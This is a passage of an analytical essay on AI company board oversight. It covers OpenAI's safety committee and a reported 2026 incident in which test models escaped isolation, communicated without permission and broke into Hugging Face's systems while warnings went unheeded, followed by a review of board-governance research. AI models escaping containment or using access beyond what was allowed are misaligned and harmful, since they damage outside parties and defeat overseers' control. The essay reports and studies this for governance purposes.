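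The exact limits are harder to establish because OpenAI has not published the contract. Not For Private Gain asked whether the committee had reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon. The answer would help show whether the committee's approval right covers only model testing or also how customers use the models.

The committee's membership is another weakness. Paul Christiano joined in September 2026, which makes five members if all four from 2024 are still there. Three of them, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, also sit on the company's board, so Kolter and Christiano would need the support of at least one of those three to stop a release.

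Committee members work part-time. If five members each spent one day a week on the committee, their combined time would equal one full-time employee's. Staff could do much of the work for them, but the Foundation has no known oversight staff of its own. The company's employees can help the committee understand a model, but they are less useful for finding out whether their own managers have left something out. A budget for outside experts would help more with that.

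The best evidence that the committee uses its power comes from Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026, as quoted by Not For Private Gain. He said "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He also said that the committee's requests for more data had caused delays on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

OpenAI's safety committee has delayed model releases, which already makes it more effective than the advisory councils at Google and Axon. OpenAI has not disclosed which models were delayed, for how long or why, so it's hard to tell whether the committee found a serious problem or only wanted more time to review the results. The lack of pushback could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked for anything very expensive. No public record shows the committee permanently stopping a release.

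### What Christiano adds

Christiano's appointment gives the committee a second specialist. Most of the other members come from business, law and the military. Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method behind ChatGPT, which teaches a model to produce answers that people prefer. He also advises the US government's AI testing centre, where, according to the OpenAI Foundation, he will recuse himself from all model evaluations and everything related to OpenAI. The recusal deals with the conflict of interest but doesn't free much of his time.

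In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at about 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He described these numbers as rough personal beliefs, not the output of a model. He also wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

A director who believes this has a strong reason to use the committee's veto, but also a reason to save it for an important occasion, because he needs the other members' votes and the staff's cooperation. His presence is therefore encouraging but doesn't show that the committee is working. Christiano seems to agree, since he asked the world to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

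### The Hugging Face incident as a test

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI traced the break-in to its own models on 20 July and disclosed it the next day.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. According to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that models were communicating with one another and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand the significance of this, and the tests resumed. Not For Private Gain adds that in late June, staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI already used a monitoring system elsewhere but did not run it on these tests. It estimates that the system's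 current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

It is not publicly known whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about these warnings. If nobody did, the committee was in the same position as the Blue Bell directors who never saw the listeria reports. If the members did know, they have more to explain, because they could have asked for the tests to stop.

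A veto over releases would not have helped, since the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The committee's formal authority is broader and covers "model development and deployment", which should include tests of unreleased models. But the committee gets its information mainly through briefings before major launches, and internal experiments don't trigger those briefings. To use its authority earlier, the committee would need a rule that certain tests require its approval or that certain alarms go straight to Kolter.

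An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) in July that the committee was overseeing the company's review of the incident. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. The company restarted that run on 28 August, according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI also set clearer rules for when to escalate a problem and who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These rules should help, but OpenAI's published account of them doesn't mention the committee or explain when directors would hear of an alert.

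OpenAI slowed work on a coming model, Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous models, required the slowdown. The decision delayed an important product, so the rules do constrain the company to some extent. It is unclear whether the committee was involved.

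The episode also showed that the rules were incomplete. In them, OpenAI had promised to decide on safeguards for models with critical abilities before any model reached that level, but Astra apparently reached it before OpenAI had done so. OpenAI had also promised to review the rules every year, but had not updated them since April 2025. The committee shares some responsibility, because OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee would approve its safety framework.

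The committee's supervision of these rules matters more because the law may not enforce them. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second, narrower document to comply with California's AI law, SB 53, and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates that document, but Not For Private Gain found that the document leaves out the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches critical abilities. If OpenAI broke that commitment, the committee might be the only body with clear authority to object.

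### Regulators and outside assessors

Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and had served OpenAI with a subpoena by early October. On 14 October, the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

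California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also accuses the company of deceiving the public and of answering subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages. The state called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

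No court has ruled on these claims. As Smalley describes the case, Bonta sued under a state law against unfair and unlawful business practices that applies to any company, so he did not need OpenAI's special agreement with his office. The case may still reveal how the committee works if the court orders OpenAI to produce minutes or let its directors testify. The public first learned of the two delays from Kolter's testimony at Musk's trial.

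On the day Bonta sued, OpenAI announced the first outside researchers who would work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which will examine its models, safeguards and monitoring. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the pilot looks much more restrictive. The assessors could still become a valuable source of information for the committee, especially if they are allowed to take a concern to Kolter without asking management first.

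Korbak, Wang and Balesni also addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter about their dismissal from the company, to the committee and two other groups. They warned that former colleagues were now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside experts, and asked OpenAI to set clear rules for such contact.

Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board can act as a trusted contact for whistleblowers, but only if employees know about the role and believe in it. The three OpenAI researchers wrote after the company had dismissed them. OpenAI could treat the dismissals as an ordinary staff matter outside the committee's remit. But if the three are right about the effect on their colleagues, the committee will hear less about the next incident, so it has a good reason to look into the case.

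### Anthropic's committee and outside ratings

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, but its record is even harder to judge. No member is known to have testified, as Kolter did, about whether the committee has ever delayed a model. A board can normally reorganise its own committees, and no agreement with a state attorney general is known to protect this one. Its independence therefore depends on the directors, and the Trust has the right to elect most of them.

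Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decided whether a model was safe enough to release. They had to share that decision and the evidence for it with the board and the Trust before going ahead. The release would then proceed unless the directors objected. OpenAI's committee has more formal power, because the company needs its approval. In practice the difference may be small. A committee that gets a polished briefing a few days before a launch will probably approve it, and Anthropic's directors could block a release by majority vote if they were worried enough.

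Outside groups have begun to rate such arrangements. In 2025 SaferAI, a French nonprofit, assessed the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria taken from other dangerous industries. One criterion was whether the board had a committee to oversee decisions about risk. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would still have scored only 52%, so the frameworks' weaknesses extend well beyond board oversight.

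SaferAI's ratings are useful for comparing what companies have promised, and a low score is a good reason for concern. A high score for board oversight is less informative, because it shows that a committee exists but not what its members ask or are told. BP had a board safety committee when the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010.

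## What statistical studies of boards found

BP is one company, so its record can't show whether board committees usually help. Economists have compared hundreds or thousands of companies to study other features of boards, such as their size and how many directors are independent. That avoids the bias of studying only famous failures. But companies mostly choose their own boards, and whatever led a company to its choice may also explain how it fared.

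### How success can weaken a board

Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, asked how directors can supervise a chief executive who helped choose them. In their model, the directors see the chief executive's early results, then bargain with him over his pay and who fills vacant seats, which determines the board's independence. A more independent board is more willing to make the effort to assess his ability, and to replace him if it finds him lacking. He prefers a less independent board and is more likely to get one if he seems hard to replace.

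Suppose a good chief executive makes a company worth $150 million and a poor one makes it worth $50 million. A replacement of unknown quality would make it worth $100 million on average. An independent board investigates and learns whether its chief executive is good or poor, while a friendly board doesn't.

| | New chief executive | After several good years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she is good | 50% | 90% |
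| Expected value without an investigation | $100 million | $140 million |
| Expected value with an investigation | $125 million | $145 million |
| What the investigation is worth | $25 million | $5 million |
| Her value above a replacement's | Nothing | $40 million |

After the good years, the executive can threaten to leave unless her friends get the next vacant board seats. Even directors who care only about shareholders would agree, because they would give up an investigation worth $5 million to keep an executive worth $40 million more than her replacement. There is still a 10% chance that she is bad at the job, and the board would then be unlikely to find out.

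Hermalin and Weisbach's later survey of the research, *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution* (2003), reported strong support for several of the model's predictions, including that companies add independent directors after poor results and that independence declines during a chief executive's tenure. But the decline may be tiny. In *CEO-Board Dynamics*, Graham, Kim and Leary (2019) tracked how boards changed within American companies from 1918 to 2011, covering more than 16,000 chief executives. The independent share of the board fell by 0.14 percentage points for each year that a chief executive stayed, a rate at which a ten-member board would take about 70 years to lose one independent director. The decline was steeper after strong results. A board's independence decades earlier predicted its later independence much better than the chief executive's tenure did.

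Graham and colleagues counted directors as independent if they had never been officers of the company and didn't share the chief executive's surname. An old friend of the chief executive could pass that test, so board independence probably erodes more than they measured. One sign of this is that chief executives earn more when more of the outside directors joined during the chief executive's tenure, according to Hermalin and Weisbach's survey.

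Share price reactions to sudden deaths suggest that some powerful chief executives had stayed too long. When a chief executive who had served for a long time, chaired the board or founded the company died suddenly in office, the share price did about 3 percentage points better than after the sudden death of a less powerful one. If these chief executives had been powerful because they were hard to replace, investors should have reacted worse to their deaths. Sudden deaths are rare, however, so this result rests on far fewer cases than the rest of the study, and it measures what investors expected, not how the companies later did.

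### Do independent boards dismiss more readily?

Companies seldom admit to dismissing a chief executive, so researchers usually use press reports, the executive's age and the length of notice to classify departures as forced or voluntary. They typically classify 13% to 21% as forced. *Performance-induced CEO turnover* (Jenter and Lewellen, 2020) instead compares how often chief executives left after good and bad share returns. It covers 2,977 American companies between 1993 and 2011, with 2,727 changes of chief executive.

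Jenter and Lewellen found that about 7.7% of chief executives left each year in the best-performing tenth of their sample, and assumed that none of these departures were due to poor performance. In the worst-performing tenth, about 18.7% left each year, and they attributed the excess to poor performance. Across the whole sample, this excess made up 38% of all departures. A second method, which allows for some performance-related departures even among the best companies, gave 55%.

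These figures include chief executives who chose to leave because things were going badly, so they don't measure what boards did. They also leave out dismissals over scandals. But they show that counts of forced departures miss many departures linked to poor performance. Chief executives aged 60 or over almost never appear in those counts, yet they left much more often after bad results.

*Board Structure and Monitoring* (Guo and Masulis, 2019) used a rule change imposed on companies to test whether independent directors cause more dismissals. After the Enron scandal, the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq required most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors and an entirely independent nominating committee, the group that proposes new directors. The study followed 1,231 companies from 1996 to 2009 and compared those that had to change with similar ones in the same industry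 that already complied.

Before the rules, at companies without an independent majority, a chief executive's chance of being forced out rose by 1.5 percentage points when share performance fell from the top quarter's threshold to the bottom quarter's. After the rules, this increase grew by 2.4 points more at those companies than at companies that had already complied. That would mean about 24 extra dismissals a year among 1,000 companies with such a fall in performance. Making the nominating committee independent had an effect of about 2 points, even at companies that already had an independent majority, and the effect was larger where the chief executive had sat on the committee.

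This is some of the best evidence available on any feature of boards, because the companies didn't choose the rules. They had still chosen the boards that the rules made them change, so they may have differed from other companies in ways that matching can't fully remove. Of the companies without an independent majority, 95% also lacked an independent nominating committee, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Guo and Masulis also used the usual method of classifying departures, so part of the increase could come from independent boards being more open about dismissals.

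The result about nominating committees is directly relevant to Anthropic because the company's president is on its nominating committee. The risk is smaller than at an ordinary company, though, because the Trust fills most of the board seats.

Chief executives may also regain some influence by chairing the board. Graham and colleagues found that after the rules took effect, board independence no longer declined with the chief executive's tenure, but long-serving chief executives became more likely to be chair.

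Boards that dismiss more chief executives are not necessarily making better decisions. In *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, Jenter and Kanaan examined 875 forced departures at 3,042 companies from 1993 to 2009. They found that boards were more likely to dismiss chief executives when the whole industry was doing badly, which a chief executive has little control over. In an earlier version with fewer companies, they estimated that a fall in industry performance from the 75th to the 25th percentile made a forced departure about 50% more likely.

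That may be one reason independent boards don't clearly make companies more profitable. Hermalin and Weisbach reviewed several studies that found no noticeable link between the share of outside directors and either profits or Tobin's Q, the ratio of market value to assets. Companies in trouble also add outsiders, which makes outsiders look less effective than they are. In Adams and Ferreira's model, a stricter board can know less than a more lenient one.

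The benefits of independence are easier to see in particular decisions. When companies announced acquisitions, the buyer's shares fell by an average of 1.86% over two days if fewer than half its directors were independent, but by 0.07% if at least half were. Companies with independent boards may have been better run anyway, but fewer other things affect a two-day price change than a year's profits.

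### Small boards

Yermack (1996), in *Higher market valuation of companies with a small board of directors*, studied 452 large American industrial companies between 1984 and 1991 and found that those with smaller boards had a higher Tobin's Q, after allowing for size, industry and growth opportunities. An earlier version with 792 companies, *The Superior Performance of Companies with Small Boards of Directors*, found that Q declined with board size between four and ten members and changed little beyond ten.

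Each member of a large board can leave the hard questions to somebody else. In line with this, Hermalin and Weisbach reported that companies with small boards were quicker to replace a chief executive after poor performance. Researchers also found that small and midsize Finnish companies with larger boards had lower profits, so the pattern isn't limited to large American companies.

A third factor could still explain both the large boards and the low values, since a company in difficulty may add directors to get help. Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen (2008) found that among complex companies, such as those with many lines of business, larger boards went with higher value. Babajide Wintoki, James Linck and Jeffry Netter (2012) used a method that accounts for the possibility that past performance shapes the current board. In a sample of about 6,000 companies from 1991 to 2003,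 they found that neither board size nor independence affected current performance.

These findings alone give little reason to prefer six directors to nine. As OpenAI's board shrank, it became able to dismiss Altman, but mainly because of which directors left.

### Why the staggered-board studies disagree

Challengers usually need two annual elections to win a majority on a staggered board. Critics say this protects bad managers, and supporters say it lets good ones finish long projects.

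*The Costs of Entrenched Boards* (Bebchuk and Cohen, 2003) found that, among the S&P 500 and other significant American companies, those with a staggered board in their charter were worth about 6% less at the median than comparable companies. *Settling the Staggered Board Debate* (Amihud, Schmid and Davidoff Solomon, 2018) put the estimate in the published version of Bebchuk and Cohen's paper at about 17%, measured by Tobin's Q.

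Staggered boards written into the bylaws were not significantly linked to company value. Shareholders can usually change the bylaws, so these boards provide continuity without giving directors much protection from removal. This supports the idea that such protection causes the harm. But the comparison rests on relatively few companies, since only about 10% of staggered boards were of this kind, according to NBER's summary of the work, *The Costs of Entrenched Boards* (2005).

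Cremers, Litov and Sepe (2014), in *Staggered Boards and Firm Value, Revisited*, also found that companies with staggered boards were worth less than others. But when they followed the same companies over time, value rose after a company adopted a staggered board and fell after it gave one up.

Both results can be true at once. Suppose company A never has a staggered board and its Tobin's Q stays at 2.0. Company B has a Q of 1.2, adopts a staggered board, and reaches 1.4 a few years later. A comparison of the two companies then shows that the one with the staggered board has a Q 0.6 lower, while following company B over time shows that its Q rose by 0.2. The gap may come from a weakness company B had before it adopted the staggered board, and the rise may be a recovery that would have happened anyway.

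Bebchuk and Cohen tried to address the earlier weakness by looking at companies that already had staggered boards in 1990 and controlling for their value that year. These companies still did worse later. This gives some support to a causal explanation, but a company can have problems that its share price doesn't yet reflect, and in the published article (Bebchuk and Cohen 2005) they called their evidence of a causal effect only "suggestive".

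Amihud and colleagues reproduced both sides' results using data on up to 2,961 companies from 1990 to 2013, but both results lost statistical significance when they changed the analysis. The negative effect was no longer significant when they controlled for other takeover defences, which companies with staggered boards also tend to have. The positive effect had depended on assuming that each company's unmeasured characteristics stayed the same for more than two decades. When they split the period in two, the effect was not significant in either half. Each half also contains fewer changes in board structure to study, so this is weaker evidence against an effect than it may seem.

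Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang, in *Staggered Boards and the Wealth of Shareholders*, used two court rulings as natural experiments. In 2010 a Delaware judge approved a bylaw that weakened a company's staggered board, and the state's supreme court reversed the decision within weeks. Share prices moved as if investors thought staggered boards reduced value. Amihud and Stoyanov found that the result was not statistically significant under some choices of method, and Cohen and Wang (2017), in *Reexamining Staggered Boards and Shareholder Value*, replied that it held up under many others. Even if the result holds, it shows only what investors believed over a few days.

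Staggered boards probably have little effect on company value on average, or raise it at some companies and lower it at others. The published version of *Staggered boards and long-term firm value, revisited* (Cremers, Litov and Sepe, 2017) found a positive effect at innovative companies and at those that depend heavily on relationships with staff, suppliers or customers. Both descriptions fit AI companies well. But a staggered board would add less protection at Anthropic than at the companies in these studies, because the Trust elects most of the directors.

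### After a dismissal

According to Hermalin and Weisbach, Denis and Denis found that companies usually do better after replacing their chief executive, especially if the departure was forced. Mark Huson, Paul Malatesta and Robert Parrino (2004) found that the improvement was larger when outsiders dominated the board and when the new chief executive came from outside the company.

Boards tend to dismiss people at a low point, though, and some low points are bad luck. If a company's profits fall from $100 million to $60 million because of a strike and a warehouse fire, profits will probably recover the next year whoever runs the company. Jenter and Kanaan's finding adds to this problem, because boards that dismiss chief executives in industry slumps will often see a recovery soon afterwards. Ewens and Marx's study of start-ups, which was designed to avoid this problem, also found that replacing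 a founder helped.

Yan Zhang and Nandini Rajagopalan (2004) found that companies that named an heir well before the chief executive left performed better after the handover than companies that chose a successor in other ways. Stable companies find it easier to plan, so planning may explain only part of the difference. Planned successions also differ a lot from surprise dismissals, in which directors can't openly prepare an heir without alerting the person they mean to remove.

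*Deadlock on the Board* (Donaldson, Malenko and Piacentino, 2019) offers a theoretical argument for settling on a successor early. In its model, directors may keep a chief executive whom they all consider bad. Suppose one director wants an engineer as the successor and another wants a salesperson. Either would be an improvement, but each director blocks the other's choice because an acceptable successor would be hard to remove later. In the model, long terms and a wide range of views among directors can make deadlock worse. OpenAI's directors had a similar problem in 2023, when they left board seats empty because they couldn't agree on whom to add.

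### How much of this applies to AI companies

Most of the companies in these studies were large, listed and several years old. Jenter and Lewellen required at least three years of performance data for each chief executive, while Anthropic has been on the stock market for a few weeks and OpenAI isn't listed. Amihud and colleagues left out companies with dual-class shares, which rules out Meta and SpaceX.

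The studies also measure chief executives' performance by share returns or profits. By that standard Altman was performing very well, since OpenAI's valuation had roughly tripled in the months before his dismissal. Jenter and Lewellen's simpler method would count his departure as unrelated to performance. A board that removes someone for misleading it, or for neglecting a mission, will look erratic in such data. Novo Nordisk fits the usual pattern much better because its chief executive left after the shares had lost more than half their value.

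A chief executive also has more bargaining power when employees are hard to replace. In the example at the start, suppose most employees would leave with her, and the company would be worth only $20 million under a replacement. The board would then keep even a poor chief executive, under whom the company is worth $50 million. An investigation would be worth nothing to shareholders, because it couldn't change the board's decision. She would have this power from her first day, even without a record of success. An investor such as Microsoft strengthens her position further if it can hire the same employees.

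A mission can have the opposite effect. The original example can be extended by assuming that a poor chief executive would also do $500 million of harm to people outside the company, which an independent board would prevent. After her good years, accepting her friends as directors still leaves shareholders with an expected $140 million, but the 10% chance of harm costs outsiders $50 million on average, which reduces the total to $90 million. A replacement who did no such harm would be worth $100 million. Directors should therefore accept her terms if they count only the company's value, but let her go if they also count the harm.

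Most board studies could not detect that difference, because Tobin's Q largely leaves out harm to outsiders and a count of dismissals doesn't measure what the directors knew. A few researchers have measured safety more directly. In *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* (2021), Kaitlin Wowak, George Ball, Corinne Post and David Ketchen examined 4,271 recalls by 92 listed makers of medical products between 2002 and 2013. Companies with women on the board announced the most serious recalls 28 days sooner, a delay about 35% shorter.

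Companies that appoint women as directors may differ in other ways, such as having managers who listen more. But the delay before a recall is a good measure of oversight, because it starts when a company learns of a defect and ends when it acts. Researchers could similarly measure the time between an AI company's first internal warning of an incident and its decision to stop the activity. So far there are too few companies, and too few incidents with known dates, to separate the effect of a board from other factors.
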